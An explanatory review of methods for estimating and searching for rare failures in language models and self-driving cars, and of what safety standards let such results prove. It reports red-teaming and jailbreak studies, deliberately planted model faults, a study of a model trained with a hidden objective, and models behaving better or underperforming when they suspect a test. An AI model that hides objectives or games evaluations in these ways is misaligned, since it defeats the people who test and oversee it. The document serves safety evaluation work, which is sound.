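Whether a language model fails depends on which query arrives and which reply the model samples, and both are subject to chance. Suppose model A fails on every reply to 1% of queries and never on the rest, while model B fails on 1% of its replies to every query. A random sample of queries with one reply each gives an expected failure rate of 1% for both models. With 50 replies per query, the expected share of queries with at least one failure stays at 1% for model A but rises to about 40% for model B.

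Jones and colleagues study rare inputs, and define a query's elicitation probability as the probability that a sampled reply shows a specified behaviour, which is r(x) for that behaviour. The highest elicitation probability among n queries is roughly the value that one query in n exceeds. A developer who has tested 1,000 queries can measure the value that one in 100 exceeds, but to predict the highest elicitation probability among 100,000 queries, they need the value that one in 100,000 exceeds.

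They extrapolate using extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. They convert each elicitation probability p into a score, −log(−log p), and assume that the highest score among n queries rises linearly with log n. They fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test set.

Suppose one query in 100 has an elicitation probability above 10^−6 and one in 1,000 has one above 10^−4. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. The method predicts that it will shrink by a third again with each further tenfold increase in the number of queries. That gives 10^−2.67 (0.2%) for one query in 10,000 and 10^−1.78 (1.7%) for one in 100,000.

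In the main test, a language model wrote queries that tried to obtain instructions for 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sizes and models they tried, 72% of forecasts were that close, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been far off. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. Underestimates are the more dangerous error because they make a model look safer than it is.

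In most of these tests, the elicitation probability was the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which takes a single step to compute. Real harmful replies can be worded in many ways. In a smaller test with sampled replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku, the method correctly predicted 75% of the time whether the worst query's elicitation probability would exceed 50%.

The forecasts assume that later queries come from the same distribution as the tested ones. That held in this experiment because the same language model wrote all the queries with the same instructions. But attackers change their methods, and Jones and colleagues leave such shifts to future work. They also checked forecasts over at most three orders of magnitude, so a forecast from 1,000 queries to a billion would extend the fitted line well beyond the range they tested.

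### Estimating rare replies with an unsafe copy

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, hold the query fixed and study the replies. For each of 313 harmful requests without any jailbreak, they compared 10,000 sampled replies with the single reply the model gives when it always picks its most probable next token.

| Model | Requests with a harmful answer: single reply | At least one in 10,000 replies |
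|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

These numbers show that Llama-3.1-8B can give a harmful answer to most of the requests, usually with a low probability, not that it is harmful 74% of the time. Some of the 74.0% may also be judge error, since a judge that wrongly flags one harmless reply in 10,000 would flag at least one reply for 63% of requests. The judge flagged replies to only 17.9% of requests for Olmo, so its false-alarm rate there must have been much lower than one in 10,000, though the rate may differ between models.

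Ten thousand replies per request is too many for routine testing. Angell and colleagues therefore use importance sampling, with an unsafe copy of the model as the proposal. They make the copy by activation steering. They compare the model's internal activations on safe and unsafe examples, take the average difference, and add some multiple of it while the model writes. The estimate for a query x is

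r(x) ≈ (1/k) Σ [p(yᵢ | x) / q(yᵢ | x)] × h(yᵢ)

where each reply yᵢ comes from the unsafe copy, p and q are the probabilities that the original and the copy give to it, and h is 1 if the judge calls it harmful. For example, say that 150 of 500 replies from the copy are harmful, and the original is on average 3,000 times less likely to write them. The estimate is then 0.3/3,000, or one in 10,000. Plain sampling with 500 replies would probably have found nothing.

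A copy that is too unsafe writes harmful replies that the original would hardly ever write, which makes the estimate unreliable. To prevent this, the researchers mix the two models' probabilities at each token, or let the original take over after the first few tokens. With these adjustments, the method matched estimates from 10,000 plain samples while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. It also worked for flattery and made-up facts in reply to harmless questions. However, 10,000 plain samples can't measure rates much below one in 10,000, so lower estimates remain unconfirmed.

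Ordinary changes in wording can greatly change the estimated probability of a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 paraphrases of each of 309 requests, without trying to make them more effective. For one request about spreading xenophobia, the estimated probability of a harmful answer from Llama-3.1-8B rose from 0.00000013 to 0.28. The higher figure comes from the worst of the 25 paraphrases, and the starting estimate is far too low to check. But shifts of several orders of magnitude were common enough that an estimate for one wording is a poor predictor of how the model will respond when different users make the same request.

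A set of such estimates is more informative. If F(τ) is the share of queries whose risk is at most τ, the chance that at least one of n new queries has a risk above τ is 1 − F(τ)^n. Angell and colleagues estimated F from 30% of their paraphrases and predicted the rest well. But they split the paraphrases at random, so versions of the same request could be in both parts. This makes the task easier than predicting the response to unfamiliar requests.

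### Failures that the proposal rarely produces

A proposal can satisfy the condition for unbiased estimates and still give the wrong answer almost every time. Suppose a model can fail in two ways, each with probability one in a million. The unsafe copy fails in the first way in half its replies and in the second way in one reply in a billion. A sample of 1,000 replies from the copy will almost certainly contain only the first kind of failure, and the estimate will be about one in a million, half the true value. If one failure of the second kind does appear, its weight of 1,000 raises the estimate to about 1. The estimates are correct on average only because these rare overestimates offset the usual underestimates.

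Yang and colleagues call this under-coverage. They warn that the weights in a sample can't show that the proposal covers failures missing from the sample. In the example, the weights would look stable.

Their own method trains the copy by changing its weights. It rewards the copy for moving towards the event and penalises it for diverging from the original's behaviour, so that the copy reaches the event in the ways the original would. They tested the method on events whose true probability they could calculate separately, mostly whether a given token appears in a short text generated by GPT-2 Small or a 2.6-billion-parameter version of Gemma-2. For GPT-2 events with probabilities between one in a billion and one in ten million, 95% of estimates made with 128 samples after training were typically within a factor of 15 of the true probability.

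Training takes 38,400 generated texts per event, so the method saves computation only for very rare events. For GPT-2 events with probabilities between one in a hundred million and one in ten million, it needed on average at least 800 times less computation than plain sampling. For an event with a probability of 0.26%, it needed about 60 times more than plain sampling.

Dorman and colleagues sample rare texts without training a proposal. Their program cuts a finished text at some point, has the model rewrite the rest, and accepts or rejects the result using a rule that favours rare texts. It repeats this with several strengths of bias and combines the samples with suitable weights. They used it to estimate how often a small model trained on children's stories writes something very hard to read. When Yang and colleagues tried the method on their token events, it found none with a probability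 below about one in 100,000.

Yang and colleagues studied events such as a token appearing in a text because nobody has reliable reference values for realistic failures that are equally rare. These events are very different from an agent deleting a database, so the evidence is weakest for the failures developers most want to measure.

### How to score an estimate

Comparing these methods requires a way to score their errors, but common scores such as squared relative error can reward bad estimates. An estimate of ten times the true value has a squared relative error of 81, while an estimate of zero has an error of only 1, so a method that nearly always returns zero can score well. Yang and colleagues instead measure error as the number of powers of ten between the estimate and the true value, and treat an estimate of zero as an infinite error.

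Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, propose a score that stays finite at zero and lets users set how much more heavily to penalize underestimates than overestimates. They applied it to estimates of how often a random text makes a small language model choose a particular, rarely chosen next token. The models had one, two or four layers, and the reference values came from about four billion random texts.

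Methods that searched over texts often found none that triggered the rarest tokens, so they estimated the probability as zero. Two other methods worked on the model's internal activations, and one of these tended to overestimate. The other, which Parulekar and Liu developed, was closer to the truth on average. It breaks a very rare event into a chain of more likely steps, much as a one-in-a-million event is six one-in-ten events in a row.

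When the score penalized overestimates and underestimates about equally, their method did better on two of the three models and nearly tied on the third. The method that overestimates did better when the score penalized underestimates much more heavily. A developer deciding whether a model is safe enough to release might reasonably prefer the overestimating method, but one choosing which of a hundred failures to repair first probably wouldn't.

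### What developers may lack

The methods of Angell and colleagues and of Yang and colleagues both need the model's weights, which outside testers of a closed model don't have. Angell and colleagues also need examples of harmful replies to build the copy. Yang and colleagues don't, but they need a signal that guides the copy towards a failure that hasn't occurred yet. If the failure is deleting a database, this signal might be the probability of issuing a delete command.

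Neither group has tested its method on agents. In principle the formula also applies to them, because the probabilities of what users and tools return cancel out of the weight, just as the simulator's probabilities do in driving. But an agent's run may contain thousands of tokens, and the weights become harder to control as the text gets longer.

Even for a developer with full access, a mistake by the judge can badly distort the estimate. Suppose the true probability is one in 10,000, and the judge wrongly flags one ordinary refusal among 500 replies from the unsafe copy. The copy refuses less often than the original, so the refusal normally has a weight above 1. That one mistake then adds more than 1/500 to the estimate, which is over twenty times the true value. A person can check for such mistakes in minutes by reading the few flagged replies with the largest weights.

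For rare inputs, nobody knows p(x), the probability that a user writes prompt x. An automated attacker can serve as the proposal distribution, since it is usually a language model and the tester can calculate the exact probability q(x) of every prompt it writes. In driving, the tester would then divide the disturbance model's probability by q(x) to get each sample's weight. For prompts, the tester would need a model of users, and small errors in that model multiply. If it is off by 20% per token, the weight of a 20-token prompt is off by a factor of 38. Attackers that settle on near-identical prompts also miss most failures.

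Developers can count categories of query more easily than exact wordings. Suppose questions about medication make up 0.1% of traffic, and a developer who expects trouble there draws 5,000 of 10,000 test queries from them, at random from the logs. Each failure among these has a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002. If 50 of them fail, they contribute 50 × 0.002 / 10,000, or ten failures per million queries. The other 5,000 queries come from the rest of the traffic. Even if none of those fail, by the rule of three the rest of the traffic could still contribute up to 600 failures per million queries, sixty times as many as the medication questions.

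## What search results can support in a safety argument

After repairing the failures a search found, and perhaps estimating how often other failures occur, a developer still has to decide whether the system is safe enough to release. Two standards for automated driving describe how to argue for that decision. ISO 21448 builds the argument around scenarios, and UL 4600 around claims. Under both standards, a developer can use the failures a search finds but cannot infer safety from a search that finds none.

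### The four areas of ISO 21448

ISO 21448, the standard on the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), sorts driving scenarios by whether engineers know about them and whether they cause hazardous behaviour. Patel, Jung and Khatun (2025), in *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality*, list the areas by number:

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 1 | Area 2 |
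| Unknown | Area 4 | Area 3 |

Suppose engineers know that their detector misses pedestrians when the sun is low. Those scenarios are in area 2. If the detector also misses people under large umbrellas and nobody has noticed, those scenarios are in area 3.

The published edition of ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* is from 2022. Study of a working draft for the next edition began on 3 July 2026, according to the standard's project entry.

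Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann (2024), in *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data*, go through the 2022 text clause by clause. Under clause 4.2.2, the size of an area represents the number of scenarios in it, not their risk. For example, a thousand hazardous scenarios that each occur once a century add up to ten occurrences a year, while a single one that occurs weekly adds up to 52.

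Under Clause 10, the remaining risk from known hazardous scenarios is acceptable if their probability meets the validation targets. Reichenbächer and colleagues infer from this that developers must know how often each of these scenarios occurs, and it's hard to see how anyone could check a probability against a target without knowing that. Clause 11 covers unknown scenarios, for which the developer has to show "with sufficient confidence" that the remaining risk meets the acceptance criteria.

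ISO defines an acceptance criterion as representing the absence of an unreasonable level of risk, and a validation target as a value used to argue that the system meets the criterion. For example, the criterion could be a maximum rate of injuries, and the target could be a number of test hours without hazardous behaviour. ISO also allows qualitative criteria.

### From an injury rate to a number of test hours

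An annex to the standard gives an example of how to get from a criterion to a target, which Putze, Westhofen and colleagues (2023), in *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems*, reproduce and criticise. The acceptable rate of harm is

A_H = R_HB × P(E | HB) × P(C | E) × P(S | C)

R_HB is the rate of some hazardous behaviour. The other factors are the probabilities that the behaviour occurs in a situation where it can do harm, that nobody manages to control the situation, and that the result is as severe as the criterion specifies. The developer solves for R_HB and calculates the testing needed for confidence α:

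τ = −ln(1 − α) / R_HB

This is the rule of three again, with hours in place of queries.

Suppose an emergency braking system sometimes brakes for no reason, and the criterion allows one resulting injury in 10 million hours. Another car is close behind in 10% of these events, its driver fails to stop in 10% of those cases, and 10% of the resulting collisions injure someone. The system may then brake without reason once in 10,000 hours, and 30,000 test hours without such an event would show this with 95% confidence. Testing the injury rate directly would take 30 million hours without an injury.

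The reduction in hours depends entirely on the three probabilities. Putze and colleagues point out that the annex assumes these are known from field data, although they partly depend on the car being tested. In one of their examples, the hazard is ice falling from a truck ahead, and a car that uses highways more often will meet more trucks. In the braking example above, if another car is close behind in 20% of events, the target doubles to 60,000 hours. The formula also covers only one hazardous behaviour, but several can lead to the same injury.

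The annex is guidance, and Putze and colleagues note that the binding clauses on hazards, triggering conditions and test strategy don't require anyone to quantify risk. They think automated driving needs a more rigorous evaluation than the standard requires.

### Where search fits

Search mainly moves scenarios out of area 3. The literature review *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023) counts 16 methods that the standard suggests for evaluating the remaining risk. According to Reichenbächer and colleagues, one of them is to vary scenario parameters systematically or at random to look for unknown scenarios.

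In *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026), some of the scenarios generated for a mobile robot had dense clusters of obstacles near its starting point, which made the planner oscillate or freeze. The paper records the clusters as a triggering condition and the planner's behaviour as a functional gap, and counts the scenarios as moved from area 3 to area 2. It treats every timeout as a safety risk because it assumes that a stuck robot may hit something while oscillating. Developers can then add the scenarios to the robot's training.

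The move does not make anyone safer by itself, because the robot is just as likely to get stuck after someone writes the scenario down. Risk falls only when a repair works or the developer restricts where the robot operates. A repair can also create new failures, which start out in area 3.

How much risk a repair removes depends on which scenarios the search found. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of large IBM software systems in which over 60% of the faults were "5,000-year bugs", each causing a failure about once in 5,000 years of operation. Repairing twenty of these prevents one failure every 250 years, while repairing one five-year bug prevents fifty times as many. Removing an unknown hazardous scenario lowers risk, as the 2023 review reasons, but the number removed doesn't show by how much, as Clause 4.2.2 warns.

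Singh, van Hassel and colleagues (2024), in *A Systematic Approach for Creation of SOTIF's Unknown Unsafe Scenarios*, use a search objective that multiplies how critical a scenario is by how unexpected it is and by its probability, which they estimate from recorded traffic. This is close to most-likely failure analysis, but it also favors unexpected scenarios. They applied it to one intersection.

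Even a search like this leaves the rest of area 3 unmeasured. Zhao and colleagues point out that a developer can reach 100% of some coverage criterion and still not know the probability of a crash in a randomly chosen scenario. Estimating that probability requires samples weighted by how often scenarios occur in use. Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, reviewed ways to reduce the field testing needed for this purpose. All of them had gaps or other substantial shortcomings, and none could fully replace field testing.

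### The claims of UL 4600

UL 4600, a standard for vehicles that drive without human supervision, requires a safety case. The standard defines this as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given application in a given environment (quoted in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, 2024). The argument is usually a tree. The top claim might be that a robotaxi is acceptably safe in one city. Below it are narrower claims, for example that the car yields to pedestrians and that it detects them early enough to do so. Test results, including those from a failure search, support the claims at the bottom.

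The current edition, published in March 2023, covers the effects of inaccurate or incomplete simulation models and of biased test and field data (UL, 2023). A developer who cites a simulated search therefore has to argue that the simulator's errors don't undermine the result. The draft that the standards panel voted on was more specific about perception. A claim of acceptable performance needed at least the rates of missed objects and false detections, according to *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021).

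A safety case must still address conditions left out of the operational design domain (ODD). UL's example is a car that isn't designed for snow. Its safety case must cover snow that nobody forecast, perhaps by arguing that the car can stop in its lane and that such stops will be rare enough. A company whose chatbot isn't meant to give medical advice could argue in the same way about the patients who will ask for it anyway.

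The standard also requires field feedback through safety performance indicators. Each indicator is tied to a particular claim and compares a measurement from the fleet with a threshold. Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024), in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators*, explain that crossing the threshold means the claim is false, but staying within it doesn't mean the claim is true. Suppose the claim is that the car detects pedestrians in time, and the indicator allows one late detection per 100,000 pedestrians. A rate of three per 100,000 would refute the claim, but a rate of 0.5 wouldn't prove it, because the car may not have recorded the pedestrians it missed altogether.

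Some indicators count losses that have already happened, while others, such as unexpected emergency stops, give earlier warning. UL 4600 requires more than the first kind. Ratiu and colleagues propose a further check, which is not part of the standard. They would judge the set of indicators inadequate if a serious incident occurred when none of the lower-level ones had crossed its threshold.

UL 4600 defines neither pass/fail criteria nor acceptable risk levels, UL (2020) said when it published the first edition. The 2023 scope still leaves out what level of risk is acceptable to society. Phil Koopman, the standard's lead technical contributor, told Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*, "We're standardizing the safety case." An independent assessor must check the case but can work for the developer, according to *Frequently Asked Questions for the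 ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, an unofficial page by a principal contributor. The assessor mainly audits whether the case is complete and traceable. Conformance therefore gives little information about how often a car will crash, and UL calls the standard's requirements necessary but possibly not sufficient.

### "We searched hard and found nothing"

A developer may want to use an unsuccessful search as evidence at the bottom of such a tree. Written out, the argument is:

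1. If the deployed system has a serious failure, some input in the search space triggers it.
2. The search tries such an input.
3. The tested system then fails as the deployed one would.
4. The failure oracle flags the run.
5. The oracle flagged nothing.

So the deployed system has no serious failure.

The conclusion follows if all the premises are true, but the first four are rarely certain. Suppose a developer gives them probabilities of 90%, 70%, 80% and 90%, each on the assumption that the earlier ones hold. The search would then detect a serious failure only 45% of the time. A developer who put the chance of such a failure at 50% before the search should lower it to about 35% after finding nothing.

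Premise 1 concerns the search space, and people can't include in it what they haven't thought of. A developer who had tried only AutoRISE's nine starting techniques, for example, would have reported that two vulnerable models were fairly robust. More searching in the same space can't show what is missing, but failures from other sources can help, such as field incidents or an independent team's findings. If the space included only 12 of 20 such failures, the search would have missed the other eight however long it ran. To check a search for attacks, testers can use techniques that other people published after the search ended.

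The second premise, search power, is doubtful because an optimiser can use its whole budget in one region of the search space. Even a million runs may all be variations on one pedestrian's walk. The rule of three doesn't apply to these runs because the search chose them rather than sampling them at random.

Testers can measure search power by planting faults. One team secretly adds known faults to a copy of the system, and another team runs its usual search on the copy. In a car, the fault might be a detector that misses pedestrians in dark coats when it rains. A language model might be given extra training that makes it give wrong drug doses to users who write like nurses. If the search finds 14 of 20 planted faults, its detection rate for faults of that kind is about 70%. Even if it finds all 20, the true rate could be as low as 86% at 95% confidence.

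With a detection rate of 70%, a search would miss a single real fault 30% of the time but would miss three independent ones only 2.7% of the time. Finding nothing is then good evidence that there aren't many such faults and weak evidence that there are none. (An old formula from software testing estimates the number of real faults by dividing those found by the detection rate. It's no use here, since zero divided by any rate is zero.)

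Planted faults may be easier to find than real ones, because somebody had to think of them first. Basing them on real incidents reduces this problem. Testers can also run the current search on an old version of the system whose failures were discovered only after release, and count how many of those failures it finds.

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) did something similar with a language model in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to investigate it without telling them what the objective was. Three teams found the objective, but the fourth, which could only send the model messages and couldn't access its weights or training data, failed. One model and four teams are a small sample, but the result suggests that a detection rate measured by a developer's own staff may overstate the rate outside testers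 would achieve.

Fidelity, the third premise, can fail even when a simulated test passes comfortably, as Fremont and colleagues found on the track. Replaying a sample of passed tests on the real system addresses this problem. A language model may also behave better because it suspects a test. Tests built from real conversations help with this, though they work best for common behaviour.

The fourth premise depends on how often the oracle misses failures. False alarms waste time, but they can't make an unsuccessful search look better than it was. If the judge passes a harmful reply, as Jev sometimes did, the search doesn't record the failure. To estimate how often this happens, people can read a random sample of the replies that the judge passed, or mix known harmful replies into its queue. If testers plant faults in the system and count only the ones the oracle flags, the result already accounts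 for the oracle's misses, so testers shouldn't subtract those misses again.

Few developers will be able to support all four premises well enough to justify the conclusion as written. They can support a narrower one, for example that their search found no perception faults in this version of the software within the tested ranges of weather and traffic, and that the same search finds about 70% of planted perception faults. That is still useful in a safety case, alongside field data on how often the car fails.

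### What a single failure can do

A found failure needs much less support. Once a tester has an input that makes the system fail, the size of the space and the search's coverage of it no longer matter. The tester still has to check the fidelity of the test and the oracle's verdict, but only for that one case, so a person can read the model's reply or engineers can repeat the driving scenario on a track.

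What the failure refutes depends on the claim.

| Claim | One confirmed failure | A search that finds nothing |
|---|---|---|
| The system never does X | Refutes it | Supports it as far as the four premises hold |
| X happens in less than one in a million uses | Refutes it only if that failure alone is common enough | Gives little support without data on use |
| No attacker with these resources gets X within 100 hours | Refutes it if such an attacker could do the same in that time | Supports it if the testers resemble the attackers and spent at least that long |
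| The last repair removed this failure | Refutes it if the failure returns | Supports it for inputs like those tested |

ISO 21448 allows for both kinds of claim about risk. Putze and colleagues quote Clause 7 as requiring that the remaining risk be below the acceptance criteria and that no known scenario could lead to "an unreasonable risk for specific road users". A car with an excellent average record could still fail to detect people in wheelchairs. One confirmed scenario of that sort could block its release under the second condition, however few wheelchair users the fleet meets. *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (2025) similarly proposes global acceptance criteria and separate criteria for particular scenarios.

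### Red-teaming in developers' reports

Developers of language models describe a new model's tests and results in reports called system cards. In some of the best-known recent decisions, developers acted because they couldn't rule out a danger. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with stronger protections against misuse for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons because it couldn't clearly rule out from its tests that the model had reached the capability threshold that requires them. That August, OpenAI treated GPT-5 as highly capable in biology, although it lacked definitive evidence that the model was. Both companies declined to treat inconclusive tests as evidence of safety, which seems right because an argument for safety from such tests would need many premises.

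The argument then depends on the safeguards, and developers do use unsuccessful searches as evidence that those work. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes classifiers that screen a model's inputs and outputs. Red-teamers spent an estimated 3,000 hours on a prototype, and none found a universal jailbreak. Anthropic then opened an updated version to the public as a challenge with eight levels. Within about a week, four participants had passed all eight, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

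The prototype's result didn't carry over to a version that people could use in practice, or to a larger and more varied group of attackers. This doesn't refute the claim about the prototype, because the updated version was built to refuse fewer harmless requests. But the UK's AI Security Institute has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested, and that record counts against any claim that a model has none.

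Claims about how much effort an attack takes are easier to defend. The example safety case by Clymer and colleagues uses the red team's results as a measure of hours per successful attack, and it allows for some attackers succeeding. The *AI Security Leaderboard* of July 2026 also reported a lower bound on cost for the two models whose safeguards its testers couldn't defeat. Such a bound depends on how hard the testers searched and which attack methods they used, so a better-funded search could still succeed.

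Red-teaming gives its weakest support to claims about ordinary use, because attack success rates don't measure how often users send the prompts. OpenAI's forecasts from replayed conversations are better evidence, since OpenAI could check them against traffic after release. These forecasts correspond roughly to field testing in driving, while red-teaming corresponds to the search for area 3 scenarios. A safety case for a language model needs both to support different branches of the tree.

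### Red-teaming in rules and standards

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to conduct and document adversarial testing to identify and mitigate those risks. Providers can use the EU's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, to show compliance. Its safety and security chapter lists red-teaming among several evaluation methods. The chapter also requires providers to draw out a model's abilities at least as well as realistic misusers could, and to guard against models that underperform in tests. The first requirement concerns search power, and the second concerns fidelity.

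Under the code, red-teaming can support a claim that a model is below some level of risk, but only together with risk modelling, risk estimates and monitoring after release. Providers define the risk levels themselves, but must justify them and leave a safety margin. Two providers could therefore follow the code and accept different amounts of risk. UL 4600 allows this too, but under the code a regulator can question the levels a provider chooses.

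The *Generative AI Profile* (2024), voluntary guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), recommends red-teaming to find flaws but says that the results need further analysis before an organisation bases decisions on them. It also advises against extrapolating a system's performance from narrow or anecdotal assessments. A developer who follows this guidance can use red-teaming to show that a flaw exists or to test a safeguard, but would have trouble using the results to show that a system is safe in general.

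ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) have done more on how to test AI systems than on what the results prove. Their technical specification ISO/IEC TS 42119-2 (2025) gives an overview of testing AI systems and builds on existing software testing standards. Following it can support a developer's claim to have planned and documented its tests properly, but the acceptance criterion for a particular chatbot would have to come from the developer or a regulator, as it does for a car.
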